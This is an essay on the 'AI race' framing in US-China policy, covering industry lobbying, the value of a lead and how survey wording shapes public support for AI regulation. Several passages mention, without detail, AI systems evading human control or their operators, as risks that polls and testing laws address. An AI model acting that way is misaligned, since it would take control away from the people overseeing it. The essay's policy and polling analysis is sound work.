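Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this belief in May 2025 when he announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President Vance had similarly warned European leaders in Paris that February about both "excessive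 regulation" and authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and war.

Democrats have mostly accepted the goal of beating China in AI. At Cruz's hearing Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and weeks later she was fighting his moratorium on state AI laws. So a politician can share that goal without agreeing that it requires giving up regulation.

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and wrote in its first line that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan's measures include removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up data-centre projects and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Only the first two reduce oversight of AI itself, since a government could speed up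 data-centre projects and still require safety tests.

Abiri does not dispute that AI matters to national security. He asks whether deregulation would deliver it, and finds that the case rests on three assumptions:

- The extra speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
- The lead makes the country safer than the rules would have.

He thinks all three are false. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. On the third, he expects fewer rules to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI that nobody can control. His title plays on "mutually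 assured destruction" because he thinks each country's sprint makes all countries less safe.

The last argument is the strongest because it does not depend on who is ahead. If terrorists used an American model to engineer a disease, Americans would catch it whether or not Chinese models were worse. His claim about innovation is too general, since some rules slow companies down and others may not. The study of Google's app store found that a European privacy law drove out about a third of the apps.

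If a lead can vanish in months, as Abiri argues, it is not worth much sacrifice, but a country that slows down could also lose it that quickly. Abiri concludes that the only way to win this game is not to play. That is good advice if the shared danger is above 4 points in the example, but in an assurance game, a country that stops racing alone gets the worst result in the table.

Abiri sees a comparable sacrifice in Beijing, where Xi Jinping has talked about seizing the high ground in AI since 2018. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering generative AI, but they kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. Any sacrifice was small, and American companies would object strenuously to the rules that remained.

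### Who promoted the race in Washington

In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Transformer documents many such appeals, going back to 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

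Some of this lobbying opposed laws much like the testing law in the earlier examples. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

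Companies have also cited the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The two companies disagree about what winning means. Selling chips to China is foolish if winning means building superintelligence first, but it might help if winning means getting the world to depend on American technology, as Trump's adviser David Sacks has argued. Export controls are also regulation, so people who invoke the race are not always arguing for fewer rules.

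Transformer has its own interests, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and whose grants helped build the case for chip controls under President Biden. Companies would also have good reason to talk about China if the threat were real. Their lobbying helps explain why the argument is so common, but a senator still needs to know whether it is correct.

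### How much restraint a lead can pay for

China is competing in AI. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its military wants AI to speed up decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese officials and companies have also shown little interest in slowing down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". For now, "if China does not follow" fairly describes the situation.

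China's goal in the race is less clear. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Even if China mainly wants economic gains, it could build dangerous systems, and its priorities could change.

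The strongest claim in the race framing is that restraint by one side would hand power to an authoritarian state. Amodei accepts a version of this. He writes that not building the technology "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. This limit is useful because people could judge a proposed rule by comparing the delay it would cause with the size of the lead.

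Suppose that American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A law that delays every release by two months cuts the lead to five months, where it stays. A law that slows the research itself, so that American companies make only ten months' progress in a year, shrinks the lead by two months every year and eliminates it in three and a half years. An opponent could say that either law slows America down, but only the second eventually puts China ahead.

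China's pace in AI development may depend on America's. Hyams says that Chinese companies have advanced largely through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. He also cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Amodei wants to stop unauthorised distillation and tighten chip controls so that democracies have more room to slow down.

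Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the think tank GovAI, doubts that Americans will ever feel far enough ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, but people who fear losing can always point to some other Chinese advantage. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Others worry that Chinese researchers will go home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

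If no lead over the rival country is ever large enough, "get ahead first" is a permanent objection to any rule that slows AI development. A senator who wants safety tests later could show it by saying now how large a lead she would need before voting for them.

### Asking a rival to slow down

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Washington in late September 2026. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Trump thinks makes the technology sound fake. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working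 groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The two presidents described AI differently. At the White House, Xi said it should be "always under human control". Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

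China had already rejected the idea of a slowdown. When reporters asked about American calls for one, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The state-backed Global Times said Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw no real conflict between Americans who want to slow down and those who do not because, in their view, both want to stay ahead of China.

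They have a point about Amodei. He proposes coordinating with authoritarian countries, but in the same essay he also wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". An analyst at the research company Omdia told the Guardian that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to lock in the American advantage, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*.

If both countries stop where they are, China stays behind, so mutual restraint in the assurance game may be worth only 4 points to China instead of 6. China would then get 5 by racing while the United States held back, and racing would be its better choice whatever the United States did. The United States would see this and race as well. Both could fear losing control as much as before and still end up at −2. To get China to hold back, the United States might have to offer something, such as access to chips or medical AI, which would shrink the lead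 Amodei wants to protect.

Chinese officials take AI's risks seriously, though perhaps not the same ones as Americans. La Opinión's *Cuál es la visión de China sobre los peligros de la inteligencia* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator published a safety framework in September calling for policies to keep AI from threatening humanity's survival and development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI that month, including a threat to the political regime. "Human control" can therefore mean control by the Communist Party. The US and China could still agree on measures that serve both governments' aims, such as testing whether AI agents obey instructions, but an American who values freedom might not want to help with all of China's aims.

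Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week.

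Bessent's separation of the two subjects is sensible. Two countries can be in a prisoner's dilemma over sales and in an assurance game over weapons that fire by mistake, so failure to agree on one need not prevent agreement on the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the trip he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Each country would then learn how carefully the other was working, which is the information an assurance game requires, though the exchange would not limit either country's speed. Ilaria Carrozza of the Peace Research Institute Oslo warned in La Opinión that anyone hoping for a binding agreement from such talks would be disappointed.

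### What voters would give up to lead

Politicians who warn about China seem to assume that voters agree with them. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test with American adults in 2018 and published it the next year. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* sets out, everyone first read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

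- The first said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a National Security Council official.
- The second said that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning about war and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

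On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent, although the write-up does not give the scale. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war, so the warning alone may not explain the result.

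The experiment is limited as a test of race framing because even the participants who read no article had read about the arms race. The results therefore don't show what people would have thought without that framing.

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND directly asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent chose 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public appears to want winning the race to be "a top national priority". But the question did not mention a race, any other priority or anything people would have to give up.

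Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 adults how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. The 43 percent can't be compared directly with the 72 percent from a year earlier, because the two figures count different answers. In RAND's survey about 45 percent chose 9 or 10, which is close to the share in Pew's top group.

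Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is more advanced in AI, while 12 percent think the United States is. In side-by-side tests, however, American models outperform Chinese ones. A voter who believes China is already ahead will find "we cannot afford to slow down" more persuasive than the evidence warrants.

The claim that leadership matters is much weaker than the claim that the country should drop its rules to lead. The polling firm Change Research tested the stronger claim on 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, using a forced choice, a question that makes people pick one of the stated options. A majority preferred stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In a survey the year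 before, majorities wanted both to keep America's lead and to have stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive.

Another poll also found wider support for protections against AI than for leading China in technology, according to *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). But the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members want protection from AI, commissioned the poll. Some voters do care about China, and a few conservative men raised it in focus groups about AI messages.

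These surveys suggest that the race framing has done more to persuade politicians than voters. Researchers could test its effect on voters directly by describing the same testing law to two random groups, telling only one that China has no such law, and comparing their support. The existing polls cannot replace this experiment, partly because Change Research told voters that stricter rules might cause the United States to lose its lead. Voters might also answer differently if they learned that a two-month delay would still leave American models five months ahead.

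## Changing which options people are offered

A pollster who asks people to choose between stricter rules and a lead over China excludes all other options. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, offered voters several policies in different combinations. The results show how much the choice of options matters.

### Two policies at a time

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the wording of every question and the answers of 1,007 likely voters. One set of questions paired three policies for advanced AI:

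- Under no regulation, the makers of AI models would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- Under mandatory standards, companies would have to guard against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make bioweapons or AI evading human control.
- Under a temporary ban, nobody could build AI more powerful than today's until research had proved that it would be safe. (Strictly speaking, this is a pause.)

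A second set of questions was about building a data centre in the voter's own community. People could always answer "not sure", so these were not quite forced choices, although the institute calls them that.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards | Temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
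| Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Data centre with AI safeguards | Data centre without AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Data centre with AI safeguards | No data centre | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| No data centre | Data centre without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

The first three rows fit a single ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last, even though 63 percent chose the ban in one question and only 21 percent in another. If the whole sample answered each question, at least 29 percent of voters must have chosen both the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban (63 + 66 − 100). These voters chose the option they liked best from those offered each time, without changing their minds.

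A group's preferences do not have to form a ranking, even if each member's do. Suppose a third of voters rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whoever decides the order of the votes can then decide the winner. The institute's results contain no such cycle, so standards would beat both alternatives whatever the order of the votes, and could be defeated only by leaving them out of the options.

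If voters believed that a temporary ban and no regulation were the only options, most would probably choose the ban, judging by these figures. Presenting the choice that way would therefore help people who want a ban and backfire on people who want no rules.

However, a light touch is least popular when it is described as "no regulation." When the institute asked whether companies or the government should set safety standards, 24 percent chose companies and 62 percent chose the government. When it asked about testing models before release, 22 percent wanted testing to be voluntary and 65 percent wanted it to be compulsory. Company-set standards and voluntary testing each attracted about three times as many people as the 8 percent who preferred no regulation to standards. The institute did not ask people to choose between either of these options and a ban, so it is unclear whether self-regulation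 would lose to a ban as badly as no regulation did.

### The same ban with a different alternative

Support for keeping data centres out of the community fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards. On its summary page, the AI Policy Institute calls this "the same ban, two framings", but it is better described as the same ban paired with two different alternatives.

Both questions worded the ban identically but offered voters different alternatives to it. In one, rejecting the ban meant accepting a data centre whose AI systems would face no additional rules. In the other, the AI systems would face guardrails, which could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers who needed retraining. A voter who would accept a data centre only if its AI were regulated should answer the two questions differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem,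 by contrast, the options were the same and only their wording differed.

To test the effect of wording, a pollster would have to keep both options the same and describe one of them in two ways. Half the voters might read that new data centres "would not be allowed" in their community, while the other half might read that their community "would stay free of" them.

Since the alternative changed, a politician hoping to win over opponents of data centres would have to provide the safeguards. A better slogan might have been enough if the wording had caused the 19-point fall. The poll cannot show which safeguards are needed, because the institute bundled them together, and some people may have cared only about the retraining.

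### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight "framings". Support was lowest for letting government experts test advanced models for national-security risks, and highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. In every framing, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two.

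But the eight questions differed in both policy and wording, so the 19-point range does not measure the effect of wording. They also differed in how fairly they presented the case against regulation. The report says that its central questions came "with the counterargument attached", yet the three pairings of policies contain no counterarguments. The standards option mentions bioweapons and loss of human control but no drawbacks of standards.

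Another question provides a better test of the institute's claim. It asked voters about a bill that would make companies safety-test their most powerful systems before release, much like the testing law in the earlier examples. Voters read that the bill would prevent large-scale harm, along with the two most common objections, that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. After reading these arguments, 71 percent supported the bill and 13 percent opposed it.

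The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and its *New Polling* (2026) presents the results as evidence that voters "want lawmakers to act". This is a reason to read the poll's wording before the summary, but not to discard the figures, particularly as the institute publishes the wording in full.

### Safety or innovation, nine times over

A pollster who writes a few pairs of options by hand may choose pairs that suit one side. A conjoint experiment reduces this problem by combining the features of each proposal at random. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

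Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. For example, one pair set a national safety proposal from governments against an international innovation proposal from technology firms. People chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a seven-point scale.

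Mixing the features at random makes it possible to separate their effects. Safety proposals came from governments as often as innovation proposals did, so if people chose safety proposals more often, trust in governments could not be the reason.

People chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points, or about 56 percent to 44. A proposal's purpose mattered roughly four times as much as who developed it or where it applied. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so people could not choose between safety and innovation. In the other 57 percent, a rough correction suggests that people chose safety about 61 percent of the time (50 + 6/0.57) and innovation 39 percent.

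Some of these choices were careless. People picked whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time, and about 39 percent failed a demanding attention test. The proposals appeared in random order, so the tendency to pick the first one doesn't bias the results, and the preference for safety was slightly stronger among people who passed the test.

The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, and weaker in Brazil and South Africa. In India it was modest, and in China it was not statistically significant. If Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. According to the study's supplement, India's result also falls just short of that standard. Both results meet it if every respondent counts equally, without the weights that make up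 for groups missing from the sample. In India, those weights made one person count as much as 17 average respondents, so a few people could affect the result considerably.

The main limitation is that each proposal had to serve either safety or innovation, so people never saw one that served both, like the shared report in the earlier example. Lundgren and Tallberg chose the proposals' features partly because they consider the two goals hard to achieve together, which builds the trade-off framing into the experiment. The result shows which goal people would put first if a regulation could have only one, but not how much innovation they would give up for safety, or whether they think they would have to give up any. Even the less popular kinds of proposal received average ratings above the midpoint, so many people who preferred safety probably did not oppose promoting innovation.

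A future experiment could vary safety and innovation as separate features of each proposal. One proposal might prevent half of serious accidents but delay new models by two months, while another might prevent a quarter of them with no delay. People's choices would then show how long a delay they would accept for a given gain in safety.

### Questions that tilt the answer

Pollsters can also influence answers without changing the policies people choose between. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame questions, whom they ask and when.

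Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which biases the results. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, suggest that people may do this when a question is new to them or they are unsure of the answer, as must often be the case with AI. The polling company YouGov measured the effect in Britain with a question about Ukraine. Between 22 and 24 percent agreed that the government was not doing enough to help, but only 17 percent chose "too little" when the other answers were "too much" and "about the right amount".

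The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements about controlling AI, and between 82 and 86 percent agreed with each. Subtracting seven points for the bias in this format would still leave at least three-quarters in agreement. A bigger weakness is that the statements mention no drawbacks. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", without being told how anyone would guarantee it or what it would prevent companies from building.

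Loaded descriptions can have much larger effects. In November 2025, when President Trump was asking Congress to override state AI laws, two polls seemed to show firm majorities on opposite sides. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology trade group, 71 percent of voters preferred a single national AI policy to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, 57 percent opposed a provision in a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", while 19 percent supported it.

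Both descriptions favour the sponsor's side. The first makes state laws sound chaotic, and the second leaves out any national law that might replace them. But someone who wants Congress to pass a national law, and wants states to be free to act until it does, could honestly give the majority answer in both polls. The AI Policy Institute offered this position as a separate option in June 2026, and half of voters chose it. Only 16 percent said states should not be allowed to regulate AI.

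A poll can also be biased against the industry. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research. The survey asked people to choose between helping workers, at some cost to technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". ITIF rightly calls this a false dichotomy. Neither option suits people who expect AI to raise both wages and profits, or those who want to retrain workers without limiting profits.

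Leaving out a "don't know" option can make a partly undecided public look evenly divided. Fox News (2026) reported in May that 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Those figures add up to 100, which leaves no room for people without an opinion. A few weeks later, the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and let people say they were not sure. Fifty-five percent were in favour, 26 percent against and 19 percent not sure. The questions differ in other ways, so the missing option may not explain the whole gap. But a preregistered experiment in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* found that offering "don't know" changes estimates of public opinion.

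All these effects are likely to be stronger when people have given an issue little thought. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The same month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated from a survey that 72 percent worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. These findings can both be true because a person may be concerned about extinction when a pollster mentions it but rarely think about it otherwise. Rethink Priorities warned that such surveys can collect "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when asked.

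### The pause polls of 2023

In the first polls about pausing AI, the effects of wording are hard to separate from everything else. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing some large AI systems. In early April, YouGov told people about the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", but didn't give them the opposing case. Sixty-nine percent supported a pause.

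YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people and randomly gave each person one of three wordings. Support for a pause was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the original wording, and 60 percent when YouGov added the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks. (Rethink Priorities gives the range as 58 to 61 percent.) YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect.

That conclusion is a bit too strong. Each group had only about 330 people, so a difference of less than seven or eight points could easily have been due to chance. The experiment makes a very large wording effect unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate one. The original wording got 69 percent in the first poll and 61 in the second, a bigger difference than any between the three wordings. Interest in the letter may have faded, or people may have answered differently in the second poll because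 they had already compared AI with nuclear war and other possible causes of extinction.

Rethink Priorities ran a poll on 21 April and estimated that 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of "more than 1,000", included the opposing view, and offered a neutral answer, which 20 percent chose. It thinks its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The neutral answer probably explains little, because about 24 percent of people took no side in this poll, compared with about 20 percent in YouGov's. The two organisations also recruited people from different panels, so the rest of the gap may have nothing to do with wording. In every version, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more.

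### Before trusting a headline

Reading the full question can change what a striking poll result appears to show. TechNet reported in its summary that 68 percent of voters think state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. But those voters agreed with a statement about "national security standards", which many people would expect the national government to set anyway.

Support for a policy can depend on which alternatives people are offered. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says that a data centre with safeguards wins "majority support" and that 72 percent of Democrats would accept one. The 72 percent comes from a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without AI rules. When voters could also refuse the data centre, 47 percent chose the one with safeguards, which is not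 a majority, and Democrats split 44 to 44.

Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. Voters in the institute's survey read several questions about bioweapons, cyberattacks and losing control of AI before they compared standards with a ban. TechNet asked about a national policy before and after a long series of mostly favourable statements, and support rose from 71 to 75 percent. That increase is small given the length of the series, but it would matter in a close result.

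The AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from online panels that people sign up for themselves, often for payment. Pew Research Center warns that such panels attract some people who rush through without answering truthfully, and that these respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". The institute gives less weight to people who fail its attention checks, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

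The best check is to compare results from pollsters with different methods and sponsors. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), University of Maryland researchers first gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Many found the argument that regulation harms innovation persuasive, but 79 percent still wanted mandatory government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people's lives, such as in healthcare or banking. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. YouGov (2026) found that 48 percent want much more regulation and another 27 percent somewhat more.

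This much agreement is fairly strong evidence that most Americans want more regulation of AI. The evidence that most want to ban more powerful systems is much weaker, because the 63 percent who chose the temporary ban had only two other options, no regulation and "not sure".

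## What happens when a message names one harm rather than another

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but a campaigner for a safety-testing law still has to decide which harm to talk about. She could say that tests might stop an AI system from killing everyone, or that they might stop a chatbot from hurting a child. Both can be reasons for the same law, and choosing which one to stress is called emphasis framing. Researchers have tested many such messages since 2020, but the results are hard to compare because some studies measured how worried people were, while others measured which policies people supported or whether they would act.

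### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

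The complaint belongs to a longer quarrel between two groups of researchers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the stereotypes each side has of the other. In these stereotypes, the "ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and accuses the "alignment" camp of taking money and regulators' attention away from people AI is already hurting. The alignment camp cares about extinction and replies that dealing only with present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Some of its members also deny that they get more than their share of the money.

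Bristow and colleagues call this division a false binary. Both groups blame competitive pressure and a lack of accountability for much of the harm, and they support many of the same policies. They disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and often about whether to put future generations or today's disadvantaged people first. But many people fit neither stereotype. Someone might expect AI to do most paid work soon, doubt that it will ever escape control, and worry mainly about the power of the companies that own it.

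If the two groups want the same law, talk of extinction may help both. A testing law could require companies to check whether a model discriminates against job applicants and whether it tries to evade its operators. But the regulator would have a limited budget. If it had ten inspectors and assigned eight to loss of control, only two would be left to look for discrimination. So even if the camps overlap, one concern may still take resources from the other.

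Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants each read five headlines with short introductions about one topic, which was either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between groups.

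The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

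One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent standard by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the standard. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported p-value implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small loss of concern remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

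The experiments measured concern immediately after people had read five headlines, so they cannot show what years of such coverage would do. People could also rate every risk highly, whereas an editor who gives the front page to extinction has to put stories about bias somewhere else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To study that, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislative agendas over time.

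In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments suggest that people don't think in either-or terms, but a campaigner with thirty seconds of a voter's time still has to choose which harm to name.

### Choosing the best and worst of eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which messages about AI's harms would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

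The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions that showed four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A given message came up about three times per person. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it. An advantage over ratings is that people who would call every message "very important" have to show which ones they prefer.

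Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did modestly well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk drew more "worst" choices, with existential risk last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can make a whole theme look weak. Mental health scored poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, people chose mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk might also have scored better with different messages, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

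A message can rank low and still persuade people, because the method only compares messages with one another. Suppose 10 percent of people would sign a petition for a testing law without reading anything. The table gives invented figures for the share who would sign after reading one of four messages, first if all the messages are strong and then if all are weak. It assumes that people always see all four and choose in line with the messages' real effects.

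| Message | Best-worst score | Would sign, if messages are strong | Would sign, if messages are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +1 | 30% | 13% |
| Children | 0 | 28% | 12% |
| Weapons | 0 | 26% | 11% |
| Extinction | −1 | 24% | 10% |
| No message | | 10% | 10% |

The scores are the same whether the messages are strong or weak, so a researcher who sees only the scores cannot tell which they are. If the messages are strong, the extinction message more than doubles the number of signatures despite getting the worst possible score. If they are weak, it has no effect, and even the winning message adds only three percentage points. Pollsters can reduce the problem by also asking whether each message would move people at all, or they can give each message to a separate random group and count how many people act.

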